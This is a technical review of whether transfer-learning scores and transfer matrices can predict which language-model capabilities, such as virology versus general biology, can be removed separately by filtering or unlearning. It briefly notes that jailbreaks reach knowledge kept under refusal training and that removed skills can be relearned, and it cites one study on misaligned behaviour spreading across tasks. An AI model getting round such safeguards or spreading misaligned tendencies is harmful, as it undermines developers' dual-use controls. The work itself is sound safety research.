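# Predicting which AI capabilities are entangled from transfer learning evidence

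## What it means for two capabilities to be entangled

A company that trains large language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots, may want a model that knows general biology but lacks advanced virology. Advanced virology helps researchers design vaccines but could also help someone design a pathogen, and too many people need general biology for the company to leave it out. The company has to decide whether to attempt this before it pays for training. Offering one version with advanced virology and one without it can mean training two models, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models, according to *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The attempt can also fail after the company has spent the money. The model without virology may turn out to be poor at immunology as well, or someone with a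 modest number of virology papers may be able to teach it virology.

Researchers can measure how much training existing models on one subject changes their performance on another. These measurements might predict which subjects can be separated, meaning that a model can lose ability in one without getting worse at the other. If so, they would give a useful warning of entanglement with little effort. Testing this requires some definitions.

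*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) describes knowledge as typically local, a fact or a pattern, whereas a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. For example, it is much harder for a developer to list everything that goes into being able to modify a virus than to list facts about one.

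The target capability is the one a developer wants to remove, and the forget set is the texts that represent it. A retained capability is one that should survive, and the retain set represents it. Adjacent domains are retained fields close in content to the target. They need their own measurements because removing the target is most likely to damage them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) use medicine as the target and biology as the adjacent domain. They chose medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Stand-ins are common in this research; other groups use Wikipedia's biology articles or the topics of children's stories.

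Transfer is the change in performance on one task caused by training on another. It can be positive, zero or negative, and it can differ by direction. For example, a general biology course probably helps a student learn virology more than a virology seminar helps them learn general biology. A transfer matrix is a table showing the effect of each training task on each test task.

Entanglement is the degree to which reducing the target capability also reduces retained ones, or to which retained ones help restore the target. It must be measured on a given model with a given method. It may also be directional. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), which studies how models store facts about countries' capitals and languages, gives a separate entanglement score for every ordered pair of tasks. Transfer and entanglement don't necessarily occur together. For example, biology training might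 improve a model's virology by teaching it the vocabulary, but deleting the virology might still leave the biology untouched.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses "entangled" in a second sense, to mean that two fields share structure inside a network. Shared structure is better treated as one possible cause of behavioural entanglement, since otherwise the claim that shared structure causes damage becomes true by definition.

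### Four reasons why capabilities resist separation

Sometimes two capabilities are the same skill put to different uses. Checking that a software patch closes a security hole takes much the same ability as exploiting the hole. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, describes such pairs of requests as differing mainly in the end product the user wants. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for removing harmful uses of a concept while keeping benign ones, contains 2,583 such pairs over 68 concepts, with cybersecurity (302 pairs) and social engineering (219) the most frequent. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives an example from biology, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both vaccine designers and people who want a virus to evade the immune system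 need the answer.

In other cases there are two skills and one is a prerequisite for the other, meaning that learning the first makes the second faster to learn, or possible to learn at all. Barez and colleagues warn that a model might rebuild security exploits by combining basic programming concepts. Removing a model's programming skill would probably remove its ability to write exploits too, but removing the exploits may well leave the programming intact, and the model would then already have some of what it needs to relearn them. General biology is likewise a prerequisite for virology, so the company in the opening example should worry at least as much about the model easily relearning virology as about damage to its biology. Wybitul raises a worse possibility, that harmless work needs every component of a harmful skill. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention has long listed precursors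 alongside the weapons themselves, which suggests that experts can at least sometimes find components to control.

Two capabilities may also be entangled only in a particular network. Neural networks store more features than they have dimensions, so unrelated features share neurons (superposition). The early layers of a language model also process words and grammar for every subject. Ronchetti lists both, along with shared technical vocabulary, as causes of dual-use entanglement, and describes that entanglement as intrinsic to how transformers (the standard language-model architecture) represent text.

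"Intrinsic" looks like too strong a word for entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues trained six small models on the same English Wikipedia text, using a technique that steers biology knowledge into a separate part of the network. They applied it for a different share of the training steps in each model, from none to all. They then tried to remove biology from each model with the same three methods and the same data. For an equal amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost roughly a quarter as much performance on the retained text as the most entangled one under two of the methods, but the advantage was only about 1.3-fold under the third, with overlapping error bars. Since the data and methods were fixed, the difference has to come from the models, although the special training may have changed more than their entanglement.

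The remaining reason is that training data mix subjects. One web text in Rathi and Radford's collection is about hydroponic growing but also mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A developer who filters whole documents can't remove this medical content without also removing the gardening. Such fragments can add up if they are left in. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. When Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents, they reduced medical ability by the same amount with less damage to biology ability.

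Double uses and prerequisites are facts about the subject matter, so they would hold for a human student too, and no training procedure can remove them. Shared structure depends on the model and mixed data on the training corpus, so a developer can hope to remove both, at least in part, through training. An experiment that removes virology and finds biology damaged measures only the combined effect of all four. The distinction matters for prediction because a similarity score taken from inside an existing network may mostly reflect how that network happened to be organised. The score could then be a good guide to editing that network but a poor one to training a new model from scratch.

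### Ways of limiting a capability

A capability limit is any intervention meant to leave a model without a target capability. The most direct is data filtering, in which the developer uses a classifier to find text about the target and removes it from the training data. The resulting model has a fixed set of capabilities, so producing a different set requires another training run.

Unlearning further trains a finished model to raise its error on the forget set or to scramble its internal response to such text. The objective usually includes a second term to preserve the model's performance on the retain set. This takes far less compute than a new training run, but it may suppress the capability without removing it.

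In gradient routing, the model trains on all the text, but text about the target updates only a chosen part of the network, which the developer can later delete. Roland and colleagues at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, give each sensitive field its own small module of extra neurons. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run with four modules yields sixteen possible configurations.

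A developer can also withhold specialised training by building a general model and skipping the later, concentrated training in the target field. The nearest laboratory counterpart is what Roland and colleagues call model branching. They train a base model on general text alone and then fine-tune a separate copy on each sensitive field. Their base model was not trained on the sensitive sets, whereas a commercial model's general corpus probably contains a fair amount of virology already, so withholding on its own should be a weaker limit than filtering.

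All of these depend on someone being able to specify the target. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) questions whether a developer can single out a topic such as synthetic biology for removal, and adds that users can supply the missing information in their prompts.

Two other safeguards are refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and classifiers, which screen its inputs and outputs. Roland and colleagues describe both as behavioural layers over knowledge the model still has, which is why a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, can reach that knowledge. Unlike removal, these layers have the advantage that they can treat two requests for the same information differently. Anthropic allows that some dual-use capabilities may be inseparable by any method. If a skill's two uses can't be separated, developers can control only who uses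 it. Wybitul therefore proposes that providers verify users before answering in sensitive fields.

### The form of a forecast

Barez and colleagues observed that entanglement makes the side effects of unlearning hard to predict, and called for models that estimate how a modification will spread through a network. Such a forecast needs a predictor measured before a capability is limited, an outcome measured afterward, and a test of whether the two rank pairs of capabilities in the same order.

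Transfer is one candidate predictor. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) gives another, a score computed from the model's internal representations before any unlearning. The score divides the spread of examples within the forget and retain sets by the distance between the centres of the two sets, so a high value means that the sets overlap heavily.

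There are two outcomes worth predicting. Collateral damage is the fall in retained capabilities caused by a limit, compared at an equal reduction in the target. Without the second half of that definition the measure is useless, because a method that barely touches virology will spare biology too. Wybitul and colleagues handle this by comparing models at the point where the loss on biology text has risen by 0.4. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, use a ratio:

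$$c = \frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

PPL is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text; *f* is the forget set and *e* is the evaluation set. If perplexity quadruples on virology (the forget set) and doubles on biology (the evaluation set), *c* is 0.5. A value near 0 means the removal was selective, a value near 1 means it hurt both sets about equally, and a value above 1 means it hurt the evaluation set more than the forget set. The other outcome is the amount of retraining needed to restore the target capability.

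For the test, Su and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. With *n* pairs and no ties,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a pair's rank on the predictor and its rank on the outcome. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. Their predictor has no access to gradients or to any unlearned model. They also score it on subjects that were absent when they fitted it, since otherwise it could simply memorise which subjects are fragile.

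A good ranking lets a developer decide which limits to try first. A company considering a single pair also needs to know how much damage has followed from a given score in the past, because even the safest pair on a list may still be unacceptable. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) offers a stricter forecast. It gives a condition that a developer can check in advance, under which no update can achieve the required forgetting without making the retained loss worse. This guarantee covers only one of the many steps in a full unlearning run.

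### Why the standard is a model that never saw the data

A model can have some ability on a target it was never trained on, so removal should not be judged by how close the model comes to knowing nothing about the target. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories after filtering out those about deadlines, and it still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model does 65 per cent of the way through training. Predicting such a story mostly requires knowing English. Similarly, a model with no virology in its training data would get some virology right from its knowledge of general biology.

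The sensible reference is therefore the never-trained baseline, a model trained from the start without the target data. Because training involves chance, Zhao and colleagues formalize this by comparing the distributions of models produced by unlearning and by retraining without the target data. For any set *B* of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a member of *B* may be at most *e*^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. Unlearning is exact when ε and δ are both zero. For most practical methods nobody knows ε and δ, so researchers compare how the models behave.

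Wybitul and colleagues use a model trained without biology as a baseline for deciding when to stop unlearning. They end a run soon after the unlearned model's loss on biology passes the baseline's, because they take any further rise to mean that the model is breaking down.

It also helps to separate the causes of damage from unlearning. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, count as collateral forgetting only the harm that retraining without the data would have avoided. Suppose a model's biology score falls by five points after a developer unlearns virology, while a model trained without virology scores three points below the original. The missing text accounts for three of the five points, which suggests that the subjects themselves are related or that the filter removed too much. The other two points come from the network and the unlearning method, and a better method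 might recover them.

Relearning should also be compared against a model that was never trained on the capability, because even that model can learn virology from virology papers. Roland and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same 512 passages, about half a million tokens, and compare how much each one improves. If the unlearned model improves much more than the filtered one, the capability was still there. This comparison depends on how well the filter works. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, sensitive text slipped through, and their filtered models reached 0.85 on the forgotten subjects, on the scale where the deadline stories scored 0.65.

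## Scores that estimate how similar two tasks are

The candidate predictors that need the least computation come from transfer learning, the practice of training a network on one task and reusing it for another. Researchers often have many trained networks to choose from and too little time to try them all, so they developed scores that estimate which will work best. Between 2018 and 2021, they went from running thousands of transfers to computing a score for an image network in under a minute. Most of this work was on image classifiers, and the researchers wanted to reuse abilities rather than remove them.

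In transfer research, training on a "source" task helps with a "target" task. This meaning of "target" differs from the target of a capability limit, so "receiving task" is a clearer name.

### From running every transfer to comparing tasks

Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018), in *Taskonomy*, measured transfer directly. They collected 4 million images of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings and annotated every image for 26 tasks, such as estimating depth, finding edges and classifying the scene. Because all the tasks used the same images, differences in transfer couldn't come from differences in the images. For each task they trained a network with an encoder, which turns an image into internal features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an answer. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network to predict the answer to a second task from the encoder's features. They kept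 this new network small and gave it little data, since a large one could have learned the second task mostly on its own. Its accuracy therefore shows how easily the answer can be extracted from the features.

Errors in depth and errors in scene classification have different units, so the raw results can't be compared directly. For each receiving task, Zamir and colleagues counted how often one source outperformed another on the same test image, and used these counts to give every source a score. The scores form an affinity matrix, which is a transfer matrix in relative units. Each entry shows how a source compares with the other sources on one receiving task, but not how much the source helps or whether it helps at all.

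The scores in the matrix depend on the direction of transfer. Transfer from surface normals (which way each surface faces) to depth worked better than the reverse, although normals are a derivative of depth, which might suggest the opposite. The rankings held up fairly well on other image collections, with a Spearman correlation of 0.857 for scene classification and 0.823 for object classification. Changing the architecture or the amount of data barely altered the overall structure, although Zamir and colleagues caution that their results are "in principle model and data specific".

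All this took about 3,000 transfer networks and 47,886 hours of GPU time, and adding a task meant training more transfers. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) avoids training transfer networks by comparing the feature maps of networks that already exist.

Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *TASK2VEC*, instead turned each task into a list of numbers. Their method takes a labelled dataset and a fixed "probe" network, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They retrain only the probe's last layer on the task, then compute how sensitive its predictions are to each of the other weights. For a single weight $w_j$, this sensitivity is an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

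$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y|x)}{\partial w_j}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability that a network with weights *w* gives to label *y* for image *x*. A large diagonal entry means a small change to that weight would change the network's answers a lot. Achille and colleagues keep only the diagonal entries and average them within each filter, a group of weights that responds to one visual pattern. This gives every task a vector of the same length, and the score for a pair of tasks is the distance between their vectors.

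They did this for 1,460 tasks of classifying species and clothing, and the distances mostly make sense. For example, recognising jeans is close to recognising denim and ripped clothing. *Supplementary material for TASK2VEC* (2019) reports a distance matrix for the Taskonomy tasks, computed in about five GPU hours. Its clusters of 2D, 3D and semantic tasks are similar to Taskonomy's, but reproducing the clusters is an easier test than reproducing the transfers.

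Closeness also turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. In a test with 50 species-classification tasks, Achille and colleagues used the distance to pick a specialised network for each task. Picking the closest one gave an error 43 per cent above that of the best available choice, which was worse than always using a general ImageNet network (30 per cent above). Specialists trained on very similar tasks were often too narrow to be good sources. They therefore subtracted a bonus for complexity:

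$$d_{\text{asym}}(a \to b) = d_{\text{sym}}(a,b) - \alpha\, d_{\text{sym}}(a,t_0)$$

$t_0$ is the vector of a trivial task, so the source task's distance from it measures how complex the source is. With α set to 0.15, this correction reduced the excess error to 10 per cent.

### Scores that need only labels or a single pass

Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, did without networks altogether. Their input is two lists of labels for the same items, one list for each task. The output is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the receiving task's label *y* for someone who knows the source label *z*:

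$$H(Y|Z) = -\sum_{y,z} \hat P(y,z)\,\log\frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\hat P(z)}$$

It is zero when *z* determines *y*. In the paper's case study, the source task is recognising whose face is in a photograph, and the receiving tasks are identifying attributes of the face. A person's identity nearly determines whether the photograph shows a man (0.017) or a bald person (0.026), but leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether the mouth is open (0.551), because the same person appears with it open in some photographs and closed in others. A face-recognition network with a simple new classifier on top identified men with 99.2 per cent accuracy, slightly better than a network trained specifically for that task. For open mouths, it reached 90.1 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for a specifically trained network.

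Tran and colleagues also proved a bound for retraining only the classifier while keeping the source network's features. The average log-probability that the retrained network gives to the correct labels on the target task is at least the source network's average on the source task minus *H*(*Y*|*Z*). The bound applies to the training data, so it is informative about new data only if the network hasn't overfitted.

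Conditional entropy requires two sets of labels on the same items, which researchers seldom have. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, removed that requirement by letting the source network supply its own labels. The inputs are a trained classifier θ and a labelled dataset for the receiving task, and the output is a single negative number, where closer to zero is better. It takes one pass of the data through the network, in three steps:

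1. Run each item $x_i$ through the network and record $\theta(x_i)_z$, the probability it gives to each source label *z*. These labels may make no sense for the new items.
2. Estimate how often each receiving label *y* goes with each source label:

$$\hat P(y|z) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\theta(x_i)_z}{\sum_{i}\theta(x_i)_z}$$

3. Predict the receiving labels from the source labels with this table, and average the log-probability given to the right answers:

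$$T(\theta,\mathcal D)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_{z}\hat P(y_i|z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big)$$

For example, suppose the source network distinguishes birds from mammals, and the new task is to tell animals that fly (A) from animals that don't (B). For four photographs with correct labels A, A, B and B, the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. These sum to 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from the flying animals, so the probability of A given "bird" is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 and that of B is 0.15. Given "mammal", the probability of A is 0.15 and that of B is 0.85.

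| Photograph | P(bird) | P(mammal) | Correct label | Probability given to the correct label | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A | 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | A | 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B | 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.71 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | B | 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.78 | −0.25 |

The LEEP score is the average of the last column, about −0.30. An uninformative network that gave "bird" 0.5 every time would make every probability in the table 0.5, so the score would be log 0.5, or −0.69. Rounding each prediction to the likelier label and computing the conditional entropy would instead give a perfect 0, since "bird" would always go with A. LEEP is lower because it retains the network's uncertainty.

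*PACTran* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that LEEP's score can be too optimistic because LEEP uses the same data, the four photographs in the example, to build the table and to test it. LEEP also works only for networks trained to classify, which excludes language models.

You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, dealt with both problems. They take the network's features, *F*, instead of its predicted labels, and calculate how probable the correct labels would be under a linear model of those features:

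$$p(y|F)=\int p(w)\,p(y|F,w)\,dw$$

The integral averages over all possible weights *w* of the linear model, because using only the best-fitting weights would reward a network for fitting noise. LogME chooses the model's two noise settings to maximize this probability, then outputs the logarithm of the probability, averaged over the items. LogME took 50 seconds for one image network and dataset, whereas fine-tuning (training the whole network further on the new task) took 161,000 seconds, including the search for good settings.

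### How well the scores predict fine-tuning

To validate a score, researchers fine-tune the networks and check whether accuracy correlates with the score. Nguyen and colleagues built 200 tasks from random subsets of a photograph collection with 100 classes, and found Pearson correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between LEEP and accuracy. These figures probably overstate how well LEEP predicts accuracy, because the tasks had from 2 to 100 classes. Tasks with more classes are generally harder, and LEEP tends to fall as the number of classes rises, so the class count alone could produce much of the correlation. When every task had five classes and 50 images per class, the correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 0.76 for one source network and 0.40 for another, though the smaller datasets may explain part of that drop. Nguyen and colleagues also used LEEP to rank nine source networks for a single task.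 It ranked them well when only the last layer was retrained, but neither LEEP nor the competing scores predicted accuracy well after full fine-tuning.

"LogME: Practical Assessment of Pre-trained Models for Transfer Learning" tested how well several scores rank ten networks on nine image datasets, using a weighted form of Kendall's correlation. This counts the pairs of networks that a score puts in the right order, subtracts the pairs in the wrong order, and gives the best networks more weight. LogME's correlation was about 0.5 at worst and 0.7 or 0.8 on most datasets. LEEP and conditional entropy had negative correlations on a dataset of textures, whose categories have little to do with ImageNet's. The paper also tested up to eight language models from the BERT generation on seven language tasks, and LogME ranked them perfectly on three.

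Later work has made these results look weaker. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, re-examined the standard test, which includes 11 image networks, several of them larger and smaller versions of the same design. They ranked the networks once, mostly from largest to smallest, and used that ranking for every dataset. Its correlation averaged 0.91, while that of LogME, the best of the real scores, averaged 0.57. After they removed the larger versions, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two of the datasets. They note that the same model also came first every time in LogME's language experiments. A good correlation on such a test may therefore show only that a score can identify a strong network, which is little evidence of how two tasks are related.

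Which score performs best also depends on the test. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran 715,000 variations of the usual experiments, compared with at most about 500 in earlier papers. Small changes to the set of source networks, the dataset or the measure of success could change which score ranked first, and no score was best in every scenario they tried. This explains why LogME did better than LEEP in one earlier paper and worse in another. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) adds that researchers often simulate a small dataset by taking a single random sample from a large one, so some published rankings may depend on which sample was drawn.

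Even a stable ranking leaves out the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues found that on a dataset of pet photographs, the same LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points. *Simple Transferability Estimation for Regression Tasks* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2023) requires only that a score put transfers in the right order, not that it approximate the transfer itself. That is reasonable for someone choosing among networks, but not for a company considering a single pair of subjects. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, comes closer to estimating the effect's size by measuring how much performance the user loses by following the score's recommendation.

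The newest methods rely less on the older scores, but they are still used to decide where to start training. *ModelLens* (2026) predicts how models will rank on a task from leaderboard records and descriptions of the models, and can also use network features. *Fishers for Free* (2025) builds on the Task2Vec idea and approximates the Fisher information from squared gradients already accumulated during training. It uses the resulting vectors to choose a task to train on before the main one, which worked better than choosing the largest dataset.

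### Why help does not imply inseparability

In all of these experiments, the researchers added training and measured performance. They did not remove an ability from a network and check what else it lost, so the correlations only show whether training on one task helps another. Applying them to capability limits requires assuming that tasks which help each other are also hard to separate. That assumption fails for collateral damage, because removing an ability can spare tasks it helps and harm tasks it doesn't.

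A model can lose one subject and keep another even when transfer between them is high. Transfer experiments usually give the receiving task little data, because transfer helps most when data is scarce. Zamir and colleagues, for instance, trained their transfer networks on at most 16,000 images, compared with 120,000 for the full networks. A large language model, by contrast, is trained on an enormous amount of general biology. Virology papers might teach a lot about cells to a model trained on little biology, but a large model can learn the same things from other texts, so filtering out virology could leave the rest of its biology knowledge almost intact.

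Low transfer between two tasks doesn't guarantee that a developer can unlearn one without damaging the other, because unrelated features can share neurons. Task2Vec seems the most likely of these scores to detect this, since it records which weights each task depends on, and editing weights that both tasks need would probably hurt both. But it measures this dependence in the probe network, not in the model the developer wants to edit. It also averages over whole filters, which could hide overlaps between individual weights.

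The scores are more useful for predicting relearning. Suppose a developer tried to stop the face-recognition network from telling men from women. A person's identity nearly determines the answer, so anyone with some labelled photographs could restore the ability by training one new layer, however the developer had suppressed it. By Tran and colleagues' bound, the same holds whenever a model is good at a retained task whose answers nearly determine the target's. A low conditional entropy of the target given the retained task is therefore a serious warning that a limit on the target ability won't last.

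A high conditional entropy does not show that two tasks are unrelated, because it gives only a lower bound on how well retraining can work. Knowing who a person is leaves considerable uncertainty about whether they are smiling (a conditional entropy of 0.521), yet features trained for face recognition still supported 90.9 per cent accuracy on smiles, against 93.3 per cent for a network trained for that task. The features evidently contained information about expressions that the identity labels did not. LEEP also gives only a lower bound on what a retrained last layer can achieve. Neither score can therefore show a developer when it is safe to try limiting a capability, which is what a developer would most like to know.

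Direction causes further trouble. Virology depends on general biology more than the reverse, but Task2Vec's symmetric distance gives one number for both directions. Its asymmetric version doesn't solve the problem, as subtracting one direction from the other shows:

$$d_{\text{asym}}(a\to b)-d_{\text{asym}}(b\to a) = -\alpha\,[\,d_{\text{sym}}(a,t_0)-d_{\text{sym}}(b,t_0)\,]$$

Everything about the relation between the two tasks has cancelled, so the more complex task always comes out as the better source, even if the other one is its prerequisite. The direction of conditional entropy is more informative. Knowing an animal's species tells you whether it is a bird or a mammal, but knowing that it is a bird doesn't tell you its species. This asymmetry is in the labels, though, and a student may well learn to recognise birds before learning any species.

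Finally, most of these scores depend on the network as well as the tasks. When Achille and colleagues replaced their probe network with an older design, the excess error of their selections rose from 10 to 38 per cent on the same tasks. Conditional entropy doesn't depend on a network, but it requires both tasks to label the same items, so it doesn't apply to "biology" and "virology", which are bodies of text rather than sets of labels.

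The problem is worse for language models. Zamir and colleagues had a separate network for each task, so they knew what each source had learned. A general language model has already been trained on virology, so its LogME score on virology questions would reflect that training, and a developer couldn't tell how much the model's other biology training had contributed. Separating the two requires a model trained without virology. That model is the never-trained baseline, and training it costs as much as imposing the limit the developer hoped to evaluate in advance. The developer could train a small one instead, but would then be assuming that its score carries over to the full-sized model.

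## Measured transfer between language model tasks

Researchers can also measure transfer between language model tasks directly. They fine-tune a copy of a model on one task, test the copy on several others, and repeat this for each task. Every entry in the resulting transfer matrix is a difference between two scores:

$$T_{ij} = s_j(M_i) - s_j(M)$$

*M* is the original model, $M_i$ is the copy trained on task *i*, and $s_j$ is the score on task *j*.

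Such matrices now take fairly little compute to produce. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) used about 1,400 GPU-hours for nine language models, roughly 3 per cent of Taskonomy's total. But a language model has usually learned something about every task already, and a few hundred or thousand extra examples add little knowledge. Much of what a matrix records may therefore be changes in how the model uses what it already knows.

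### Transfer has a direction

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks, each in 11 languages: ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene), TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) and Global-MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). For each of the 44 combinations of benchmark and language, they fine-tuned every model on at most 300 examples and then tested it on all 44. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

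Training on a benchmark in one language raised scores on the same benchmark in other languages by 1.25 percentage points on average. Scores on the other benchmarks rose by about 0.8 points, but in roughly one case in ten they fell by at least a point, which is four of the 400 test questions. The average effects between benchmarks in the same language were:

| Trained on | Global-MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
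|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | – | +0.09 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| HellaSwag | +2.55 | – | +0.36 | −0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.09 | +0.24 | – | −0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.71 | +1.24 | −0.43 | – |

Training on any of the other tasks raised Global-MMLU scores, but training on Global-MMLU barely improved scores on the others. Transfer between languages is also asymmetric. Training on Portuguese raised Spanish scores by 2.99 points, while training on Spanish raised Portuguese scores by 1.50. Relatedness between languages predicts transfer imperfectly, since training on English raised Bengali scores more than training on Hindi did, even though Hindi is more closely related to Bengali.

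The large entries are all in one column. The receiving task accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in these same-language effects, and the training task for only 2 per cent. A high entry may therefore show only that a test is easy to improve, rather than anything about the particular pair of tasks. The remaining variance combines effects specific to a pair with noise. The ranking of which tasks a given training task helps most also had little consistency across the nine models (the median Kendall correlation was 0.11), so a developer would have to measure the matrix on its own model.

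### What carries over is often not the subject

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine datasets, with 10,000 examples from each. Training on programming exercises raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 9.8 to 19.2 per cent. Training on mathematics slightly lowered its programming score, from 21.6 to 20.5.

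Similarity between the texts did not predict these effects. MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, is semantically very close to the mathematics training set, but training on it left GSM8K accuracy at 9.3 per cent. Training on customer reviews from the retailer Flipkart, which are written in a very different style, raised accuracy to 14.6 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent for Goat, a dataset of arithmetic.

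Krishna and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to statistical patterns, such as the length of answers. Goat's answers are short, while the programming answers are closer in length to worked solutions of mathematics problems. The balance of labels also matters. When the researchers raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart data from about a fifth to a half, the trained model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77 to 58 per cent.

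They also tried to reduce the matrix to a few underlying factors, using principal component analysis. Four components explained about 75 per cent of the variance, which they named reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers. If this worked, a developer could place a new task on four scales instead of measuring its transfer to every other task. However, the matrix had only 11 rows and 10 columns. Four components would explain about 80 per cent of the variance in a matrix of random numbers that size, so the 75 per cent is no evidence that the factors are real.

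Transfer between tasks can depend more on the form of the answer than on the field. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, evaluated 25 models on four tasks from materials science. Two tasks require a number (a material's band gap or its dielectric constant, both electrical properties), and two require words (its crystal system, or a missing fact about it). Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on band gaps cut its error on dielectric constants from 16 to 7.9. But models trained on band gaps identified crystal systems with 13 to 35 per cent accuracy, no better than the 13 to 39 per cent for models without that training, although both tasks start from the same chemical formulas.

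*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar pattern for misaligned behaviour, which is a trained tendency rather than a capability. In its 12-by-12 matrices, the behaviour spread readily to new subjects within one task type and weakened more when the task type changed.

This complicates capability limits, which developers define by subject. A near-zero entry between virology and immunology could mean that the fields are separable, or only that one test required essays and the other required numbers.

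### The same data can help or harm

Mathematics training gives the clearest evidence that transfer depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not improved at other tasks. Training method was a better predictor than model size or architecture of which models had improved at both.

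They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate solutions, which a larger Qwen model wrote either with or without long reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is correct. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests, the score on one programming test, and the average score on four tests that need little reasoning, such as tests of instruction following.

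| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 29.7 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, short answers | 32.3 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 40.6 | 53.2 |

Training on mathematics reduced programming performance under the supervised method and improved it under the other. But supervised training with either kind of demonstration raised scores on a planning test from 10.7 to about 69.

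Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with a second model, Gemma 3 12B, and found no consistent pattern of reinforcement learning spreading skills and supervised training destroying them. The same reinforcement learning on the same problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. Supervised training lowered Gemma's scores on every task outside mathematics but raised Qwen's on some. The demonstrations came from a Qwen model, which may explain why they suited Qwen better.

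Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified theory. They assume that a model first picks a strategy for a question and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes some strategies more common, and this preference spreads to new questions that have similar internal features. For a new question, let *S* be the strategies that the training favours and *V* the strategies that work. In the limit of long training, the probability of picking a working strategy becomes

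$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap V)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

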